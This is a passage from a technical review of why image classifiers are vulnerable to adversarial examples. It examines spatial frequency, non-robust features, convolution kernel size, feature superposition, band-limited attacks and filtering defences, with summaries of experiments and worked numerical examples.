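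The new labels were chosen in two ways. In the random version, each image received a random class, so its visible content barely helped predict its new label. In the deterministic version, every image of one class received the same new class, so all the dog images might be labeled as cats. This is a harder test, because the visible content predicts the new label perfectly during training but gives the wrong answer on the test images.

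| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, deterministic new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The networks could only have learned to label clean images correctly from the perturbations, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class. In the random version, some of these patterns could be robust features, because a perturbation can slightly strengthen robust features of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage could account for a small amount of test accuracy. The deterministic version rules out this explanation because its robust features point to the wrong class.

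The explanation also accounts for transfer attacks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the deterministic set, which they had built with a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from the set were more vulnerable to attacks computed on the ResNet-50. However, Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that non-robust features may not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit these features, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary images.

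Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how much these features reveal about the images. They built training sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then used them for ordinary supervised training and for three methods that learn without labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in missing patches and removing noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy from each set by the accuracy from natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods.

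Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training. A shortcut can still predict labels on new images, so this conclusion doesn't contradict the relabelling results. But it weakens the idea that the data alone make networks vulnerable, since the features a network learns also depend on its training task. Li and colleagues extracted the non-robust features from a supervised network, which gave supervised training an advantage in the comparison.

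### What the relabelling experiment leaves open about frequency

Neither the definition of a non-robust feature nor the relabelling experiment refers to spatial frequency. The oscillating brightness score described earlier responds only to the lowest frequency, but it would still be a non-robust feature if it predicted the label. The attack that created the relabelled images could use any frequency, so the 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 could come from coarse patterns, fine patterns or both. Yin and colleagues thought it likely that the invisible detail in their high-pass filtered images was related to non-robust features, but they did not test the connection.

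Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, looked for the connection using another of Ilyas and colleagues' methods, which adjusts a randomly chosen image until a network's internal activations match those for a different image. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images differed from natural ones mostly at low frequencies for an adversarially trained network and mostly at middle frequencies for a standard one. This suggests that non-robust features in CIFAR-10 are finer than robust ones, but not that they are at the highest frequencies.

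The same paper gives a mathematical argument for why attackers would prefer high frequencies, but the argument fails because it relies on a bound that holds at every frequency. The paper proves that the total absolute change in an image's pixels is at least as large as the change in its lowest-frequency component, and concludes that low-frequency attacks must distort the image more. Each component is a sum of pixel values multiplied by complex numbers of size 1, so none can change by more than the total change in the pixels.

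### Why a faint signal is fragile

A simple example shows why useful fine detail could still be easy to attack. Take a grey 32×32 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a linear score that multiplies each pixel by +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. With a budget of ε = 8/255, an attacker can shift this score by

1,024 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.32,

whatever the arrangement of plus and minus signs.

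Suppose that images in class A contain a faint checkerboard of amplitude 0.005, and images in class B contain the same checkerboard with light and dark reversed. If the signs of a score's weights match the checkerboard in class A, the pattern adds 1,024 × 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 0.05 to the score in class A and subtracts the same amount in class B. The attack shifts the score by 0.32, about six times as much, so it reverses the answer. Now suppose that images in class A are also brighter than mid-grey by 0.2, and images in class B are darker by the same amount. If all the weights are positive, this difference raises the score for class A by 1,024 × 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 2.05 above its value for a mid-grey image and lowers the score for class B by the same amount. A shift of 0.32 is too small to reverse that answer.

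The fine signal is fragile because it is faint. A brightness difference of 0.005 would be just as fragile, and a checkerboard of amplitude 0.2 would be as robust as the large brightness difference. Fine detail is more often fragile in practice because photographs have little energy at high frequencies.

A faint signal can also be very accurate, because its accuracy depends on its size relative to its variation within each class, not relative to ε. Suppose each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise mostly cancels in the checkerboard score, leaving a standard deviation of 0.016, about a third of the signal. Lighting and exposure make average brightness vary much more between photographs. If its standard deviation within each class is 0.15 and all the variation is Gaussian, the error rates are as follows.

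| Signal used by the classifier | Error on clean images | Error under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard only | 0.07% | nearly 100% |
| Brightness only | 9% | 13% |
| Both, weighted for the best clean accuracy | 0.03% | nearly 100% |

The most accurate linear classifier weights each signal by its average size divided by its variance. In this example, the classifier is about 230 times as sensitive to a change in the checkerboard's amplitude as to an equal change in brightness. An attack on the checkerboard therefore outweighs the robust brightness signal, even though that signal is still in the image. A much more robust classifier is possible, but it makes more mistakes on clean images, so training for accuracy alone would produce the fragile one.

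Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this for two classes with Gaussian distributions. The best classifier measures differences relative to how much the data vary in each direction, whereas an ℓ2 attacker's budget is the same in every direction. For a fixed total variance, an attack causes the least extra loss when the data vary equally in every direction. Natural images are far from this because they vary much less at high frequencies. In the same model, adversarial training makes the classifier behave as though the data varied more evenly, so it relies less on directions with little variation.

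Deep networks are not linear, but some of their components may also help them use faint signals. Batch normalization, for example, rescales the values inside a network during training so that they have similar sizes. Wang, Wu and colleagues hypothesized that this helps networks learn from high-frequency components, which are usually weaker than low-frequency ones. Their experiments were consistent with this hypothesis, since batch normalization sped up training least when the images contained only the coarsest patterns.

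### Dependence on the dataset

If adversarial examples arise because networks use whatever patterns predict the label, the frequencies that attacks exploit should depend on the training data. Measurements by Maiya and colleagues fit this prediction. They found that perturbation gradients were mostly at high frequencies for standard CIFAR-10 networks, but not for TinyImageNet or ImageNet networks. This result contradicts the claim that adversarial examples are always high-frequency.

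Maiya and colleagues also measured how much training depends on each part of the spectrum. They divided the 64 frequencies into four equal bands and trained networks on images with some of the frequencies in one band removed at random. They trained 36 networks per dataset, using nine removal rates for each band, and tested them on normal images. Removing 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Even very high removal rates in the highest band had little or no effect on TinyImageNet and ImageNet networks.

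The small loss on CIFAR-10 seems to conflict with the poor results of networks trained only on high-frequency parts. A possible explanation is that random removal left a tenth of the low-frequency components in place, so the networks could still learn something from coarse patterns.

Another comparison also showed that a finding from one dataset may not hold on others. Wang, Yang and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from CIFAR-10 images and measured how much the network's score for a class changed. They found that adversarial training shifted the most influential frequencies from the high end towards the low end, and concluded that reliance on high-frequency features makes networks vulnerable. When Maiya and colleagues repeated the test on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, low frequencies had the most influence even in standard networks.

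Image size might explain the differences between datasets. A CIFAR-10 picture can hold at most 16 cycles across its width, so the outline of an animal may need some of the highest frequencies. In a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph, 16 cycles is only a seventh of the maximum. Maiya and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking TinyImageNet and ImageNet pictures before training, and reported similar behaviour across image sizes. They also saw the same differences between datasets when they used ℓ2 attacks or a second convolutional architecture, VGG-16. These checks make it more likely that image content matters, but they don't identify which property of the datasets is responsible.

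The ImageNet results also show that a network need not rely heavily on every predictive pattern. Fine detail alone was enough for about 50% accuracy in Yin and colleagues' experiment, yet standard ImageNet networks were most sensitive to coarser patterns. One possible reason is that coarse and fine patterns in ImageNet provide much of the same information, so a network that has learned the coarse ones gains little from the fine ones. The two papers divide the spectrum differently, so their results can't be compared exactly.

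The 2025 filtering experiments in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* are harder to reconcile with this account. Attacks on convolutional networks worked mainly through middle and high frequencies on both Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, whereas Maiya and colleagues found low and middle frequencies most important for Tiny ImageNet. Some of the disagreement may come from the methods, since the 2025 paper filtered finished adversarial examples and Maiya and colleagues measured gradients. But vision transformers were more vulnerable at lower frequencies than convolutional networks on the same datasets, so the training data cannot be the only influence.

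## Convolution kernels, attention and shared neurons

Two proposed explanations are based on the design of the network. The small kernels of convolutional networks may explain which frequencies attacks use. Superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, may explain why attacks work at all.

### How small kernels could favour high frequencies

A convolutional layer's filter, or kernel, is a grid of weights with which the layer computes a weighted sum at each position in the image. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a wave pattern that enters the layer comes out with the same frequency, though its strength and position may change. Without activation functions between them, L such layers multiply the strength of each frequency k by

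β̂[k] = ŵ₁[k] · ŵ₂[k] · … · ŵ_L[k],

where ŵ₁ to ŵ_L are the Fourier transforms of the kernels. Tsuzuku and Sato used this property to explain why their single-wave attacks worked. They proved that if the layers are linear and do not shrink the image, the input change that disturbs the output most is a single Fourier wave. The proof doesn't identify which wave, since that depends on the trained weights.

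Training has preferences of its own here. Many settings of the weights fit the training images equally well, and gradient descent tends towards some of them even though nothing in the loss asks for it, a tendency known as implicit bias. In 2018, Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues worked out this bias for linear networks. Fully connected networks end up with the smallest ℓ2 norm of the overall weights β, whatever their depth. Convolutional networks whose kernels are as wide as the image instead favour a small value of

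Σₖ |β̂[k]|^(2/L),

which favours using few frequencies, and does so more strongly as the network gets deeper.

Depth has its effect by changing how large the weights must be to produce a given response. To multiply a frequency by b, the L layers need factors whose product is b. The sum of squared weights is smallest when the factors are equal, and is then L · b^(2/L). Suppose that two frequencies are equally useful and their responses must add up to 1. With one layer, the sum of squares is 1 if the network uses a single frequency and 0.5 if it splits the response equally between the two. With two layers, it is 2 either way. With four layers, it is 4 for a single frequency and about 5.7 for an equal split, so the network does better to drop one of the frequencies.

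This result doesn't favour high frequencies over low ones, and practical networks use kernels only a few pixels wide. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, proposed that these small kernels account for the preference for high frequencies. Their argument uses the Fourier uncertainty principle, which says that a pattern confined to a small area must contain a wide range of frequencies. A kernel as wide as the image can consist of a single wave and respond only to that frequency. A kernel three pixels wide can't be that selective. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 it blurs the image, but it still lets through half the amplitude of a wave at half the maximum frequency. A network with small kernels therefore can't respond to only a few low frequencies.

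The researchers also stated a theorem that shrinking the kernels increases the share of the overall weights' energy at high frequencies. Their 2020 proof does not establish this. It uses the uncertainty principle, which rules out confining the energy to any narrow band, high or low, and so does not show that the energy shifts towards high frequencies. The step from one layer to several also fails for the blurring kernel. In a long row of pixels, that kernel has about 92% of its energy in the lower half of the frequency range. If the proof were correct, two such layers would have at most 85% there, the product of the two shares. They have about 98.5%, because blurring twice removes more fine detail than blurring once. Small kernels make it hard to ignore high frequencies, but experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network relies on them.

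### Tests with kernels, shared weights and transformers

In the journal version of this work, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (2024), Caro, Ju and colleagues compared three kinds of network on five datasets: one with image-wide kernels, one with small kernels, and a locally connected network, which also had small kernels but learned separate weights for each position in the image. For each network, they computed the frequency below which half the energy lies, both for the learned weights and for PGD perturbations. In nonlinear networks, they used the gradient of the output in place of the weights.

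On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this halfway frequency was higher with small shared kernels than with image-wide ones. The results differed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, which Caro and colleagues attributed to a lack of useful fine detail in those images. The bias therefore seems to need both a network that picks up high frequencies easily and data in which those frequencies are useful. The locally connected networks also differed clearly from the convolutional ones, so the effect requires weights shared across positions as well as small kernels.

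One experiment tested the effect of kernel size directly by training linear networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 with kernels from 3×3 to the full 32×32. The share of the weights' energy at high frequencies fell as the kernels grew, and kernel size made a larger difference with three hidden layers than with one.

In another experiment, Caro and colleagues tested how easily each network learns from a given frequency band. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 training and test image. The pattern depended only on the image's class and contained only low, medium or high frequencies, so a network that learned the pattern could label the images without using their content. They adjusted the pattern's strength in each band to make the task as difficult as possible.

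| Linear network | Accuracy, no added pattern | Low-frequency pattern | Medium-frequency pattern | High-frequency pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-wide kernels, L = 3 | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small kernels, separate weights, L = 3 | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Small shared kernels, L = 1 | 41.8% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Small shared kernels, L = 3 | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

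All the networks found the low-frequency pattern, but only the deeper network with small shared kernels made nearly full use of the other two patterns. This is the most direct evidence for the explanation, because every network had access to the useful signal and only the design differed.

The 2020 version includes a similar test of nonlinear networks, with the class pattern scattered over about a tenth of the frequencies. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 97.8% with small kernels and from 52.4% to 87.2% with image-wide ones, but only from 48.5% to 54.9% in a fully connected network. The convolutional preference for a few frequencies therefore appears to persist with activation functions, which Gunasekar's theorem does not cover.

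Vision transformers hardly use convolution. Their attention layers let each patch of an image draw on information from any other patch, however far away. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 pixels on CIFAR-10, and stopped training a ResNet-18 early to match their accuracy of about 80%. Adversarial perturbations for all three transformers had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet. Smaller patches led to higher-frequency perturbations, as smaller kernels do.

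A transformer's first layer is still a kind of convolution, because it applies the same weights to every patch. When the researchers gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations moved to even lower frequencies. Caro and colleagues also compared pretrained models on ImageNet. Purely convolutional models had the highest halfway frequencies, followed by models that combine convolution with attention, and then pure transformers.

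None of these changes made a network hard to fool. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the PGD attack of Ortega Caro and colleagues succeeded on every test image for 16 of their 18 CIFAR-10 networks, and on at least 99.7% for the other two, both transformers. The 18 networks included fully connected networks, networks with image-wide kernels and networks with every patch size. The 2020 abstract reports that larger kernels and transformers reduce the high-frequency bias but not the overall susceptibility to attacks. The abstract of the 2024 version repeats only the first finding.

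A success rate near 100% at a single budget could hide differences between networks, since one might be fooled at 1/255 and another only at 6/255. But it is enough to show that adversarial examples do not require local convolutions. Local convolutions affect which frequencies an attack uses, and attacks on the other designs succeed at other frequencies.

### Image statistics, depth and weight decay

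Other researchers expect the opposite tendency from the same preference for few frequencies. In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) studied convolutional networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The representation cost of a function is the smallest total squared weight a given network needs to compute it. They showed that, for a linear network with L layers and a single channel, weight decay amounts to penalizing the same sum of |β̂[k]|^(2/L) as before.

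With one layer, squared error as the loss and image frequencies that vary independently, the solution is simple:

β̂[k] ≈ β̂₀[k] / (1 + λ/τ[k]).

Here β̂₀[k] is the response that training would produce without the penalty, λ is the strength of the penalty and τ[k] is the variance of the training images at frequency k. If λ = 1, a frequency with a variance of 100 keeps 99% of its unpenalized response, while one with a variance of 0.1 keeps only 9%. Since natural images vary most at low frequencies, Godfrey and colleagues predicted that networks would be most sensitive there, and that greater depth or stronger weight decay would make sensitivity follow the image statistics more closely.

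However, the formula gives only how much the penalty shrinks the response. Without the penalty, the response can be largest where the images vary least. In the earlier example, the most accurate classifier was about 230 times as sensitive to a faint checkerboard as to brightness. Weight decay counteracts this sensitivity, and how much remains depends on how strong the penalty is and how well the faint detail predicts the label.

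Godfrey and colleagues measured how fast a network's output changes as a wave of each frequency is added to the image. In nonlinear networks with image-wide kernels, trained on CIFAR-10, this sensitivity followed the image statistics more closely as depth or weight decay increased. Changing the training data changed which frequencies VGG networks, which have small kernels, were most sensitive to. When trained on unfiltered images, these networks were generally less sensitive to higher frequencies. When the researchers removed the low frequencies from the training images, the networks' sensitivity was lowest near the filter's cut-off and higher on either side.

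The theory also failed to predict that networks trained on the filtered images would still be sensitive to the very lowest frequencies, which those images did not contain. Randomly initialized networks were often less sensitive to these frequencies, so the sensitivity was not simply left over from before training. The predictions could also fail for networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, and for networks trained by comparing images with one another rather than by predicting labels. Residual connections are standard in modern image classifiers, so the results on plain networks may overstate how many of these classifiers the theory covers.

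The low-frequency sensitivity that Godfrey and colleagues found is compatible with the high-frequency bias that Caro and colleagues found, because the first study compared frequencies within one network and the second compared network designs. A convolutional network can be most sensitive at low frequencies and still respond to fine detail more than a transformer does. The findings on depth are also compatible, because depth strengthened the match with image statistics most clearly when kernels covered the whole image, and strengthened the high-frequency bias when kernels were small.

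*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) found that the spectrum of adversarial perturbations closely resembled the network's sensitivity at each frequency. That sensitivity varied with the dataset, training method and architecture. Ordinary ImageNet models were most sensitive at medium and high frequencies, contrary to the simplest version of Godfrey's prediction. When training included a penalty that pushed a model's sensitivity towards the middle frequencies, PGD perturbations moved there too.

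### Interference between features

The second explanation, superposition, does not involve convolution or require image inputs. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. A layer with m neurons can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, and the features are in superposition. Individual neurons then help represent several unrelated features.

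Three features in two dimensions can point 120° apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer holds the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. A later layer can read the first feature by projecting this sum onto v₁, which gives

a₁ − a₂/2 − a₃/2.

Raising the first feature by 1 therefore raises its own reading by 1 and lowers the other two readings by 0.5 each. The unwanted change in the other readings is called interference, and an attacker can use it to lower the first feature's reading without changing the feature itself. If the first feature has a strength of 1, raising the other two by 0.5 each cuts its reading to 0.5.

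Small overlaps add up when there are more features. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions and each pair overlaps by 0.2, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. An attacker who changes every feature by at most ε, choosing the signs so that the effects add, can shift one feature's reading by about 21ε, compared with ε if all the directions were at right angles. Ordinary inputs rarely cause this, because most features are absent from any one image and the interference from the few present partly cancels. A network can also subtract a small constant from each reading so that the rectifier removes weak interference.

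Interference causes mistakes in some arrangements but not in others. In the 120° arrangement, the strongest feature always has the highest reading. This isn't true of four features spaced 90° apart in the same plane, with the first opposite the third and the second opposite the fourth. If their strengths are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, the first has the highest reading. Raising the third feature's strength to 0.25 reduces the first reading to 0.75 and leaves the second at 0.8, so the network picks the second feature although the first is still the strongest.

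Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small linear networks on a task of this kind in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (which first appeared as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*). Each input contained separate pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct label was the class with the most total evidence. The network had to compress the evidence into m dimensions before classifying the input. Because this rule determines the correct label for any input, the researchers could recompute the label after every attack and count only genuine mistakes.

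They derived the ℓ2 perturbation that best turns class j into class k:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W maps the input into the narrow layer and the vectors w_k and w_j read out the two classes. PGD perturbations closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is an exact match. That sounds impressive, but the match is weak evidence for superposition. The formula is simply the gradient of a linear network, and PGD follows the gradient whether or not the features overlap.

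Their other tests are more informative. When the narrow layer had one dimension per class, the learned directions were at right angles and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no genuine mistake. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. With five dimensions and the same ratios of classes to dimensions, it fell from 92.0% to 87.2%, 59.0% and 33.5%. At both widths, networks whose learned directions overlapped more were less robust, although the wider layer did better at every ratio except the lowest.

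Results from the small networks may also explain why attacks transfer between models. When the pieces of evidence occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When evidence for some classes regularly occurred together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

### Superposition as a main cause

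Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggested that interference may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They started from small networks, introduced by Nelson Elhage and colleagues in 2022, that compress a list of feature strengths and then rebuild it. Gorton and Lewis's networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. Such a network stores more features when the features are rarer in the data, so they could change the amount of superposition without changing the network's size. They trained 30 networks and attacked them with ℓ2 perturbations a tenth as long as the average input.

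Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99 for attacks calculated from the known feature directions. Vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, in which each feature interferes with only one other. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one comparison an ordinary network had about twice the average interference of a robust one. Robust networks were often harder to attack than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well.

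Nobody can count the features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They took ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different ℓ2 budgets, and fitted sparse autoencoders to their activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each activation from only a few of them. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. Adversarial examples also activated about 1.1 times as many directions as clean images early in the network, and two to four times as many after the third block.

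Gorton and Lewis wrote that they had no other hypothesis for the lower reconstruction error. The shift away from fine detail under adversarial training suggests another explanation, that the activations of a less responsive network may simply contain less information to reconstruct, however the features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points to untested confounds in this measure. The survey describes a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues that estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over an autoencoder's directions. That estimate sometimes rose with adversarial training, depending on how hard the task was for the size of the network.

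Superposition would also explain why perturbations look like noise to people. According to Gorton and Lewis, an attack on one feature works by slightly changing many others that share its directions but are otherwise unrelated. The resulting mixture of patterns has no recognizable subject. Gorton and Lewis offer this as an interpretation and did not measure any spectra.

The superposition argument explains the lack of structure better than it explains the high frequencies. A sum of many unrelated patterns has its energy spread across frequencies in much the same way as the patterns themselves, so a sum of coarse blobs would look meaningless but still be coarse. To produce fine-grained noise, the features that the attack changes must already respond to fine detail. Superposition doesn't explain why they would, but small kernels and predictive detail in the data both could.

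### Predictions that separate the two explanations

If kernels determine which frequencies attacks use, changing the kernel should shift the perturbation's spectrum even when the number of features stays the same. Superposition alone gives no reason to expect a particular shift. Caro and colleagues did find that the spectra shifted, but they did not measure how many features their networks stored. Attacks also succeed on networks without convolutions, which is consistent with superposition but equally consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up.

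If superposition causes vulnerability, robustness should change with the number of features per dimension even when the kernels stay the same. Small artificial networks behave this way, but Gorton and Lewis acknowledged that they could not directly change the amount of superposition in real classifiers. The closest test is the narrow layer in vision transformers described earlier. Stevinson and colleagues found low robustness even at the layer's full width, where the output had as many dimensions as classes, enough to keep the classes separate. Overlap between classes at the output is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these transformers are vulnerable, though features in earlier layers may still interfere with each other.

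The superposition explanation also predicts an attack's side effects, which the kernel explanation does not. An attack that turns a truck into a car should also raise or lower the scores of other classes, by amounts determined by their overlap with those two. Stevinson and colleagues calculated these amounts from the output layer's weights and compared them with the effects of real perturbations, leaving out the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. The predicted pattern is thus weak in the wider networks, although attacks succeed against them too. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

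Weight decay could provide a sharper test because it matters to both lines of research. In transformers without an added narrow layer, Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Godfrey and colleagues found that weight decay brought sensitivity closer to the statistics of natural images, which favour low frequencies. Stronger weight decay should then produce attacks that are both coarser and more dependent on interference. Neither group measured both effects in the same networks.

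## Attacks limited to one frequency band, and networks made to ignore fine detail

Most of the evidence so far describes which frequencies networks respond to and attacks use. Researchers can also intervene to test the strong form of the claim, that sensitivity to fine detail is why adversarial examples exist. If it is true, an attack that changes only low frequencies should fail, and a network that can't use fine detail should be hard to fool. The first prediction has failed in every test described here, and the second has failed in most, with one partial exception.

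### Confining an attack to one band

A band-limited attack is PGD with one extra operation. At each step, the attacker filters the gradient of the loss so that only the chosen band remains. If M is a mask with the value 1 inside the band and 0 outside it, F is the Fourier transform and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, the filtered gradient is

g_B = F⁻¹(M ⊙ F(∇ₓL)).

The attacker then steps along g_B instead of the full gradient. Zhang, Luo and colleagues called this attack F-PGD in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (2024).

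Removing part of the gradient weakens the attack less than one might expect. Take an image of two pixels with the gradient (3, 1). Its low-frequency part is the average, (2, 2), and its high-frequency part is the alternating remainder, (1, −1). A small step along either part still raises the loss. More generally, if the loss is roughly linear across an ℓ2 budget ε, the best change within the band raises it by

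ε · ‖g_B‖₂ = ε · √s · ‖∇ₓL‖₂,

where s is the band's share of the gradient's energy. A band with a quarter of the energy gives half the effect, so the attacker needs a change twice as long. Ordinary networks fail well within the usual budgets, so an attack can succeed even in a band where the network is several times less sensitive. Success at one generous budget therefore shows that a band is vulnerable, but not that it is as vulnerable as the others.

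With an ℓ∞ budget, the perturbation doesn't stay entirely within the band, because taking signs and clipping both put some energy back outside it. Zhang and colleagues therefore added F-PGD-L, which omits both operations and scales the filtered gradient so that the average absolute change per pixel value equals the step size α. Its perturbations stay inside the band, but individual pixels can change by more than ε, so its results are not directly comparable with those of ordinary ℓ∞ attacks.

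### Low-frequency attacks on standard and defended networks

By 2019, several groups had found low-frequency attacks surprisingly efficient. One possible reason was that these attacks had fewer directions to search. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this with four masks that each kept the same number of frequency components: the lowest ones, a middle band, the highest ones or a random selection. They used a version of repeated FGSM with momentum and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The networks are from around 2017, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

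The low-frequency attack always succeeded more often than the attacks with the other three masks, so its efficiency did not come from a smaller search space. This was true even for NASNet, an undefended ImageNet network, although the strong form of the claim predicts the opposite. The comparison somewhat favours low frequencies, however, because the "middle" and high bands contained patterns so fine that many networks respond only weakly to them. When each mask kept 18% of the components, the low band covered the bottom 43% of the range in each direction, but the "middle" band began at about 64% of the maximum frequency and the high band at about 90%.

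On NASNet, the low-frequency attack was weaker than an unrestricted one, as expected of an attack with fewer options. On an adversarially trained network, it was stronger than the unrestricted attack when the attacker took only one step, and when the attacker aimed for a chosen wrong label with a budget of 32/255. Adversarial training had made unrestricted attacks much less effective, but the low-frequency attack worked about as well on this network as on NASNet. Sharma and colleagues suggested that adversarial training might rarely generate low-frequency examples for the network to learn from. That fits the heat maps described earlier, in which adversarial training mainly reduced errors at high frequencies.

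More recent defences can have a similar gap. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared networks trained against several kinds of attack at once on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes. With one such training method, RAMP, robust accuracy was 25.5% under an ℓ∞ attack but only 2.9% under ACE, an attack that shifts an image's colours smoothly and therefore mostly changes low frequencies. Another method, MNG, had the opposite weakness, with 4.7% under the ℓ∞ attack and 30.3% under ACE. The paper's own defence, which identifies the type of attack from its spectrum and then processes the image accordingly, reached 13.6% under the ℓ∞ attack and 37.4% under ACE. Colour attacks don't have to stay within a small ℓ∞ budget, though, so part of ACE's success may come from making larger changes.

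Zhang and colleagues attacked narrower bands of 224-pixel ImageNet photographs. Their standard network labelled 73.2% of unattacked images correctly. Its accuracy fell to between 3.0% and 6.8% when F-PGD used any one of the seven bands from 15–30 cycles to 105–120 cycles, and to 17.5% when it used the lowest band, 0–15 cycles. The attack on the lowest band was weaker, but that band contains only about 1.4% of the image's frequency components, about an eleventh as many as the 75–90 band. Some of the damage may have come from energy that the sign operation put outside the band.

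The same pattern appears in Qwen3-VL-2B, a recent open vision-language model with about two billion parameters. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran PGD on this model with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using 400 multiple-choice questions about images from the SEED-Bench benchmark. They took the sign of the gradient before filtering the perturbation, so only the final clipping could move energy out of the band.

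| Frequencies the attack could change | Attack success rate | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.3% | 95.3% |
| Low only | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| High only | 82.3% | 94.8% |

The gap between the low- and high-frequency success rates is 13 questions out of 400, too small to suggest a real difference. But random noise also changed about half of the model's answers, whichever band it was in. Random noise had little effect on the classifiers in earlier sections, so this model's answers seem to have been unstable before any attack. The experiment is good evidence that the model's weakness isn't confined to fine detail, but weaker evidence about adversarial directions in particular.

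### JPEG compression and low-pass filters as defences

If the harmful part of an attack is fine detail, filtering out fine detail should remove much of the attack and little of the picture. JPEG compression does something similar with widely available software. It cuts an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of cosine waves and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are usually larger for finer waves, so faint high-frequency changes often round to zero.

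Early experiments tested these defences against attackers who ignored them. An attacker who knows about a low-pass filter G attacks the combined system f(Gx) instead of the network f alone. Since G keeps some frequencies and deletes the rest, the gradient of the combined system with respect to the image is

∇ₓL(f(Gx), y) = G · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), where u = Gx.

The low-pass filter removes high frequencies from the gradient as well as from the input. Ordinary gradient steps on the combined system are therefore low-frequency, apart from the effects of taking the gradient's sign, and the attacker wastes almost no effort on changes that the filter would delete. The filter protects a network only as far as the network itself resists low-frequency attacks.

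Filtering can still force the attacker to use a larger perturbation. Suppose a linear score is equally sensitive to all 1,024 wave patterns in a 32×32 image, and a filter keeps a quarter of them. By the formula for band-limited attacks, the attacker then needs a perturbation with twice the ℓ2 length to move the score by the same amount. This protection shrinks if the filter also removes evidence for the correct label, because the score then starts closer to the decision boundary.

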